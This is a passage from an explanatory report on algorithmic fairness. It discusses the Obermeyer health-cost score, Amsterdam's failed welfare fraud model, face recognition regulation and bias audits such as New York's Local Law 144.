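Calibration does not guarantee fairness either. A developer could give everyone in one group that group's average risk, and the scores would still be calibrated. If the average were above the threshold, the tool would flag the whole group, including people whose records showed them to be safe. The spread of risk in the example above also reflects only what the tool measures. A group may look hard to predict because the questionnaire covers the wrong things, in which case the group's higher false positive rate would be a fault of the tool. A gap in error rates is therefore a reason to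 look for the cause, even when the scores are equally well calibrated for each group.

Both sides also rely on recorded arrests. Chouldechova points out that American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the FBI's figures for 2015, so many people with no new arrest may have reoffended. Suppose half of each of two groups reoffend, but police catch 60% of the offenders in one group and 80% in the other. The recorded base rates will be 30% and 40%. A score can be perfectly calibrated to those records and still rate the more heavily policed group as a third more likely to reoffend. In that case, policing would have produced the difference in base rates that causes the mathematical conflict. Nobody can tell from the Broward data how far this is true, because they include only crimes that police recorded.

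### A health score that predicted cost

In health care, researchers did have a second measure. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial score that American health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as a dedicated team of nurses and more appointments. Here a high score brings a benefit, so the harmful error is scoring a sick person too low. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

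The score did not use race as an input. It was designed to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, and by that standard it was fair. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, those costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who checked only whether the score predicted costs equally well for both groups would have approved it.

Obermeyer and colleagues also had the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. At the score where automatic selection began, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney function than white patients with the same score.

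The explanation is that the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so lack of cover can't be the reason. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to reach even for insured people, and that distrust or doctors' attitudes may also reduce the care Black patients receive. A score that predicts cost accurately will underestimate the needs of anyone who gets too little care.

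The researchers tested the effect of the target by training new scores on the same kind of data and changing only what the scores predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the score predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The score based on chronic conditions was less useful for an institution that mainly wants to control spending, because patients in its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%.

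The study's better-known estimate is that Black patients, who made up 17.7% of those the original score selected automatically, would make up 46.5% without the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated this by replacing healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The calculation uses patients' actual health, which a real score would have to predict in advance, so the 26.7% figure is a better guide to what changing the target can achieve.

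The company that makes the score confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It worked with the researchers to try a score that predicted a combination of cost and health, and this removed more than four-fifths of the bias on one measure. Few findings in this field have led to such a simple and effective fix, which was possible because hospitals record illness separately from spending. Courts have no comparable record of crimes that police never solved.

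### Amsterdam's welfare model

Dutch officials had strong reasons to be careful with risk scores. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam gave its welfare recipients risk scores and investigated those with the highest scores. The scores appeared to discriminate by gender and by skill in Dutch, which can be a proxy for ethnicity, according to the online project *rotterdam risk score*. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group that obtained the model and its training data, found that the model also used information about people's relationships and mental health history. Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never tested the model for bias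 against vulnerable groups. France's social security agency gave a similar answer about its own model.

In 2019 Amsterdam began developing Smart Check, a model intended to screen new welfare applications fairly. It flagged some for investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit people's homes. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used fifteen facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of cases, and save €2.4 million a year.

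Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the original model by several definitions of fairness:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
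| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants by the last measure and non-Dutch applicants by the others. Fairness measures conflicted in the same way in the COMPAS dispute. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones deserved investigation, and with base rates that far apart, the measures were bound to conflict. The base rates are also doubtful, because they rest on staff judgements that the city admitted were open to interpretation.

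Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged. In a first test on applications from 2021 and 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city then changed the weights of past cases in the training data. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those of Western nationals and less to those of non-Western nationals, and it did the reverse for the other cases.

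On the test data, this almost removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. It also widened the gap on the measure in the last row of the table and made the model more likely to wrongly flag parents, a group the city had not checked. The theorems rule out complete equality on every measure, but a more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in describing such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed.

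In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city stopped the pilot that November, after spending roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

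The model probably flagged too many people because its threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Raising the threshold would have been easy. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The city had tuned the weights to old cases, and the 2023 applicants may have differed from the people in those cases, but chance may also have contributed. A 22% gap between the sexes could easily be due to chance if the model wrongly flagged 10% of applicants, but probably not if it wrongly flagged 30%.

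Hilde Weerts, a Dutch researcher, argued in an April 2026 interview for Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that we can be certain of discrimination only after it has happened. Amsterdam's experience fits that view, since its model passed the bias test but failed with real applicants. The city's *Researchworthiness* page in the Dutch Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use. The page still lists fairer treatment and better detection than staff among the model's advantages, although the pilot had shown neither.

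### Comparing scores with human decisions

If an agency drops a biased score, people will make the decisions instead, and their decisions may be biased too. Amsterdam, unusually, measured its caseworkers' bias and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. More than half of the investigations into applications found nothing wrong. In the first test, the original model was more biased than the caseworkers, but the reweighted version looked substantially fairer than the caseworkers.

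The pilot should have let the city compare the model's bias directly with the caseworkers', but accounts of it differ. Pulitzer Center reports that a person also reviewed each application. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not make the comparison.

For the health score, Obermeyer and colleagues could see whom the hospital finally enrolled after doctors had considered the scores. They compared those patients, 1.3% of the sample, with equally large groups chosen by simple rules:

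| How patients were chosen | Black patients | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Human review made little difference. The hospital enrolled about the same share of Black patients as a random draw would have, and those it enrolled had no more chronic conditions. A score with a better target would have found patients with more than twice as many. The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, because enrolment also depended on administrative rules and perhaps on which patients wanted to join. Even so, it does not suggest that a doctor's review will correct a biased score.

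Chouldechova cites a large body of research in which statistical tools tend to predict more accurately than professionals. The computer scientists Dressel and Farid challenged this for COMPAS, a risk score used in courts, arguing that people with no legal training predicted reoffending at least as accurately and fairly. *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* instead concludes from their study that COMPAS was more accurate than individual people and only as good as a group of twenty. The comparison with individuals is more relevant to bail hearings, where one judge usually decides, but the participants were not judges.

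Comparing COMPAS with judges' real decisions is difficult. If a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed a crime after release, so the records don't show which detentions were false positives. Judges also rarely state a probability, and without one, nobody can check whether a given estimate corresponds to the same reoffending rate for Black and white defendants. ProPublica could measure the bias in COMPAS because the software had given every defendant a risk score.

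## Rules and proposals for use in public decisions

People who accept the same evidence about errors disagree about what governments should do. Some want to ban certain uses, however accurate the system is. Others would permit them after independent testing and under continuing oversight, and others think existing discrimination law is enough. Much of the disagreement concerns surveillance, cost or public safety, and lower error rates would not settle it.

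### The case for prohibition

Campaigners most often call for a ban on or a halt to live face recognition in public places. *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), by the British civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, calls face recognition intrusive and objects that police and companies have spread it without any specific legislation. Other groups call the live cameras "indiscriminate", according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. These objections would apply even if the software made no mistakes. On this view, greater accuracy can make the threat worse, because a more accurate system is better at following people from place to place.

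In support of face recognition, the Home Office reported that police used it to stop 86 registered sex offenders at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival and arrested seven of them for breaching court orders or notification rules. If the matches were right, an accuracy test would count all 86 as successes, including the 79 people police did not arrest. Whether police should stop people like those 79 is a separate question about police powers.

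San Francisco banned its own agencies from using face recognition in 2019, and Boston did the same in 2020. Supporters of both bans cited racial bias as well as surveillance. Unlike the voluntary withdrawals by IBM, Microsoft and Amazon, these laws bind officials whichever supplier they use. But arguments based on errors become weaker as the software improves, and NPL's results for Idemia suggest that some of it has improved a great deal. Anyone who would ban even an unbiased system has to argue from surveillance instead.

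Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* calls on the UK government to halt the rollout at least until auditors have thoroughly examined how police forces handle data and privacy. The human rights group Liberty asked for a halt to expansion during the government's consultation, according to Computer Weekly.

### Permission with testing and oversight

On 4 November 2026, the UK government set out plans for a law that would require the police to have biometric technologies independently tested for bias by age, gender and race. Officers could use face recognition only when they believed wanted people might be in the area. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules, and a separate code would cover shops and other businesses. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) adds that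 the framework will extend to other public bodies and that one regulator will take over the work of several existing ones.

The government's main argument is public safety. Fixed live cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and the Metropolitan Police reported 10.5% less crime in the area than a year earlier. The arrests are evidence of a benefit, but the fall in crime is weaker evidence because it may have had other causes, and the announcement includes no comparison with similar areas without cameras. Gikay (2026), a legal scholar at Brunel University, also opposes bans and moratoriums, citing both arrests and tests of the software's fairness.

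In research for the ICO, 53% of people named accuracy among the most important factors in regulating police use, more than named officer training (35%) or safeguards against bias (33%).

As Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster oversees police use of these technologies. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomes the plans but asks who will decide whether a particular technology is acceptable, how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog will have enough resources. The plans also require independent testing, but a test result applies only to one version of the software at one threshold. Police chiefs have changed thresholds quickly before, reversing a stricter one within a month in 2024. Unless the law ties permission to the tested version and threshold, a force could pass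 the test and then change either.

None of this is law yet. As of 17 November, the government had not yet presented its Police Reform Bill to Parliament. When the consultation opened in December 2025, the government said new laws would take about two years to pass. On 25 November, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology. The committee's *New inquiry* (2026) mentions concerns about bias in face recognition.

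For now, the ICO supervises the police through data protection law. Local Government Lawyer reports that the ICO audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*, reports that forces complied better when using live cameras than when searching stored images. That is worrying because those searches are the ones that rely on the biased Cognitec software.

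These audits examine whether a force keeps proper records, trains its staff and tests its systems for accuracy and bias. They do not replace a measurement of error rates like NPL's. The ICO agreed the scope of its first police audit with the forces beforehand, according to Computer Weekly. That is common in auditing, but it means a problem may be missing from the findings only because it fell outside the agreed scope.

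### Relying on discrimination law

Opponents of special duties argue that discrimination law already applies whether a person or a program makes the decision, and that new paperwork would cost small companies most. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado expressed part of this view in May 2024, when he signed a state AI law that he wanted legislators to improve. He wrote that discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct, while this one regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. He also wrote that its complex requirements could hold back innovation.

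In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose tests disproportionately excluded Black applicants and had no proven connection to the job, whatever the employer had intended. Lawyers use the term "disparate impact" when a neutral rule or tool falls more heavily on a protected group. An employer can defend such a tool by showing that the job requires it.

Colorado's act required developers and users of AI in important decisions, such as hiring, lending and housing, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Users also had to assess their systems' effects and give people a way to appeal. The act was originally due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026 after failing to agree on a rewrite.

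In an executive order signed in December 2025, President Trump criticized the Colorado act on different grounds, arguing that a ban on "algorithmic discrimination" could force AI models to give false results in order to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The argument has some force against a demand for equal outcomes, because a tool that predicts accurately will flag two groups at different rates if their base rates differ. It doesn't apply to a demand for equal accuracy, since a face matcher that stops confusing Black women with one another gives fewer false results.

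Existing law depends on enforcement, and the federal government has been pulling back from it. In April 2025, Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact by the organisations it funds, which include many police forces. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue under such rules, so people harmed by a neutral-looking police tool had depended on the department to act.

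Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so an executive order cannot remove it and individuals can still sue. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023, alleging that the company's screening software contributed to his rejection from more than 100 jobs. Workday denies that its software discriminates. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers using its software. In May 2025, she let the age claim go forward on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

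The case also shows the practical weakness of relying on lawsuits. Showing disparate impact requires the results of many decisions, but a rejected applicant sees only one. Mobley sued before he could obtain those results from Workday or its customers.

In Britain, equality law already creates something like a duty to test, because it requires public bodies to consider how their policies may affect different groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in favour of Ed Bridges, represented by Liberty, in his case against South Wales Police. Although the judges had no evidence that the force's live face recognition was biased by race or sex, they ruled that the force had broken the law by never trying to find out. They did not accept the supplier's commercial secrecy as an excuse.

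### New York's hiring audits

New York City has the best-known law requiring bias audits. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or classifies job applicants and substantially influences the decision. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it.

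The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

Here is an invented example:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 81 | 27% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 200 | 56 | 28% | 0.93 |
| Black women | 100 | 18 | 18% | 0.60 |

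Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. If the auditor compared only women with men and Black applicants with white applicants, the ratios would be 0.84 and 0.86, both above 0.8, although the ratio for Black women is only 0.60. New York sensibly also requires ratios for groups defined by both sex and race, but small samples make these imprecise. With 100 Black women applying, their true selection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 26%, and their ratio from about 0.35 to 0.85.

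If a tool gives scores, the auditor instead calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This can miss a gap at the score the employer uses to decide whom to interview. Suppose half of each group scores above the median, but 8% of one group and 2% of the other score high enough to get an interview. The published ratio would be 1.00, while the ratio for interviews would be 0.25.

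The impact ratio also measures outcomes, not accuracy. Software that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.00 for every group but would be no use for finding qualified applicants. A low ratio does not prove that the software misjudged anyone, because the groups' qualifications may have differed. To measure accuracy, an auditor would need to know how well applicants would have done the job, and employers do not know this about the people they rejected.

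The law sets no minimum ratio. Under this law, an employer could publish the 0.60 and keep using the software, though a rejected applicant might cite the figure in a discrimination case. Employers therefore have a reason not to publish, and the fines are small, at $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so they would not have tested the age claim against Workday.

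For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Many of the other employers may not use software that the law covers. Employers judge for themselves whether a tool influences decisions enough for the law to apply, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

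New York City has done little to find out whether companies are violating its rules. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. The department found one violation among the 32 companies it reviewed. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

### What a duty to test has to specify

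The New York law answers some questions that other regimes leave open, and the answers determine how much a test can reveal:

| | New York hiring tools | UK police face searches | EU high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | An independent auditor | NPL, for the Home Office | Usually the provider |
| On what data | Past applicants, or test data if there are too few | Volunteers' photographs and custody images | Data suited to the system's purpose |
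| Which groups | Sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations | Ethnicity, gender and age | No fixed list |
| What gap fails | None | A significant gap with real consequences | No fixed figure |
| Who sees the result | The public, in summary | The public, once the ministry publishes | Mainly regulators |

The UK column describes current practice because the planned law is not yet in force. NPL's tests are far more informative than New York's because NPL knows who is in each photograph and can measure errors directly. But publication depended on the Home Office, and the ICO learned of the bias only about a week before its December 2025 statement. A duty to send each result to the regulator by a fixed date would have prevented that delay.

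The UK government also plans a public register of the AI that police use and the steps forces have taken to check it. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* found no further details of the plan. The register would be most useful if it listed the software version and the threshold, which the Home Office and police chiefs have so far refused to disclose.

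A fixed limit on the gap between groups has drawbacks too, because ratios are unstable when errors are rare, and a small difference can hide a large ratio. Regulators could instead set the highest false match rate they will accept for any group, in line with NIST's advice on choosing a threshold. The limit would have to be specified for a database of realistic size.

### Europe's bans and delayed duties

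Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places except to look for particular victims or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* gives the text of the last two exceptions. A judge or independent authority must normally approve each use.

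These limits depend on the purpose of a search and apply however accurate the software is. But Statewatch calls the act's safeguards vague and easy to circumvent. The exception for suspects helps explain why campaigners are dissatisfied, since cameras looking for one suspect still scan everyone who walks past. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, also lists some police uses of biometric categorisation and individual risk assessment as banned.

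The ban does not cover searches of stored images, such as those that led to the known wrongful arrests in the United States. Systems for these searches fall into the act's high-risk category, as do many systems for hiring, credit, welfare and policing. Providers of high-risk systems must check their data for bias and reduce any they find. For some face identification systems, two people must separately check a match before anyone acts on it, although national law can exempt the police.

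The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* attributes the delay mainly to a lack of technical standards, without which companies could not easily show that they complied. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

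Systems already in use get more time. If a company puts a hiring tool on the market before December 2027, the duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Existing systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change. Cooley's table lists 2030 as the deadline for all high-risk systems that public authorities use, but the regulation gives that date in a paragraph about systems introduced before the duties start. A welfare office that first introduces a risk score in 2028 should therefore comply from the start.

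This arrangement spares organisations the cost of replacing working systems, but it also gives them an incentive to leave old software unchanged. This is a drawback because updates can reduce bias, as Cognitec's appear to have done.

### American limits on police searches

American states have tried several kinds of limit on police use of facial recognition, and some of their laws refer to test results. Virginia required legislative approval for local police use in 2021, then allowed it in 2022 under certain conditions. The software must find at least 98% of true matches in a NIST evaluation, with minimal variation between demographic groups. The 98% requirement limits missed matches but not the false matches that lead to wrongful arrests. In NPL's test, Cognitec's software found more than 98% of true matches because its threshold was set low, but it also produced many false matches.

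Washington State's 2020 law requires companies that supply face recognition to public agencies to let outsiders test it for accuracy and for unfair differences between groups, a right that the first auditors of gender classifiers did not have.

Since October 2024, Maryland law has allowed police to use face recognition only to investigate certain crimes. A match cannot justify an arrest without additional evidence that police obtained independently. This requirement could prevent more wrongful arrests than any standard for the software, provided courts refuse to treat a line-up built on the match as independent evidence.

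### Testing for bias needs sensitive data

To compare error rates by ethnicity, an auditor has to know people's ethnicity. European data protection law treats this as especially sensitive information, along with health, religion and sexual orientation, because governments and employers have used such records to persecute or exclude people. An organisation that never collects this information protects privacy but cannot check whether its system works equally well for everyone. Amsterdam left nationality out of its welfare model, but it needed applicants' nationality to discover that the model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others.

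The AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 regulation extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to those that make or use other AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that the extension does not require anyone to test for bias. The European Commission had proposed a looser standard for using sensitive data. Europe's data protection authorities recommended allowing this use only where strictly necessary, according to National Law Review, and legislators restored that condition.

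An organisation has to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must restrict and document access, keep the data from other parties, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

Two of these conditions may get in the way of good audits. If nobody else may access the data, an organisation may find it hard to let an independent auditor recalculate its results. Early deletion makes it harder to check whether a correction lasted, because the organisation would have to collect the data again. Amsterdam's correction, for example, did not last. The conditions still have a sound purpose, since a database of welfare applicants' ethnicity would do serious harm if officials misused it or somebody stole it.

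Auditors can sometimes test for bias without collecting sensitive data from the people a tool is used on. NPL's volunteers stated their own ethnicity, so NPL did not need to ask the people police were searching for to state theirs, but the sample was small and may not resemble the people in real searches. A paired test with invented applicants needs no sensitive data, but it cannot measure how often a tool is wrong about real people.

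Another option is to guess ethnicity from names, addresses or photographs. New York does not let its auditors do this, so people who decline to state their race or sex drop out of the ratios. Wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a tool is wrong about 10% of one group and 2% of another equally large group, and the guesses put one person in five in the wrong group. If the mistakes in guessing are unrelated to the tool's errors, the auditor will measure:

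- 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4% for the first group
- 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6% for the second group

The gap falls from 8 percentage points to 4.8, and the ratio from 5 to about 2.3. An auditor can correct for this if they know how often the guesses of ethnicity are wrong, but measuring that error rate requires knowing some people's true ethnicity.

### Passing an audit as a justification

Some critics worry that audits make harmful uses look acceptable. Once a system has passed, officials can answer objections about surveillance or unfair policing by pointing to the result. Goodman and Trehu (2022) warn in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* that a weak audit can give false assurance about a system and excuse harms the audit was supposed to reduce.

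In a mild example from the UK announcement, the Home Office described its new search algorithm as "without bias", which goes further than NPL's results. Even if the description were accurate, it would not address Big Brother Watch's complaint that the technology is intrusive. It also would not justify keeping custody images that police should have deleted, or stopping people from ethnic minorities more often for a scan.

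The objection is less convincing as a reason not to test. British forces used the Cognitec software for years without a published test of its bias. Campaigners would have had less evidence against the software without NPL's later measurements. Testing also led Amsterdam to abandon its model.

The risk is greatest when passing a test is the only condition for using a system. The European rules on live face recognition reduce this risk by limiting the permitted purposes however accurate the system is, so a supplier cannot make a banned use legal by improving its software. The UK plan partly limits use by requiring police to believe that a wanted person may be nearby. That will nearly always be true in a large city, so the requirement will restrict police very little unless the law also specifies how serious the suspected offence must be and how many people police may scan to find one suspect.
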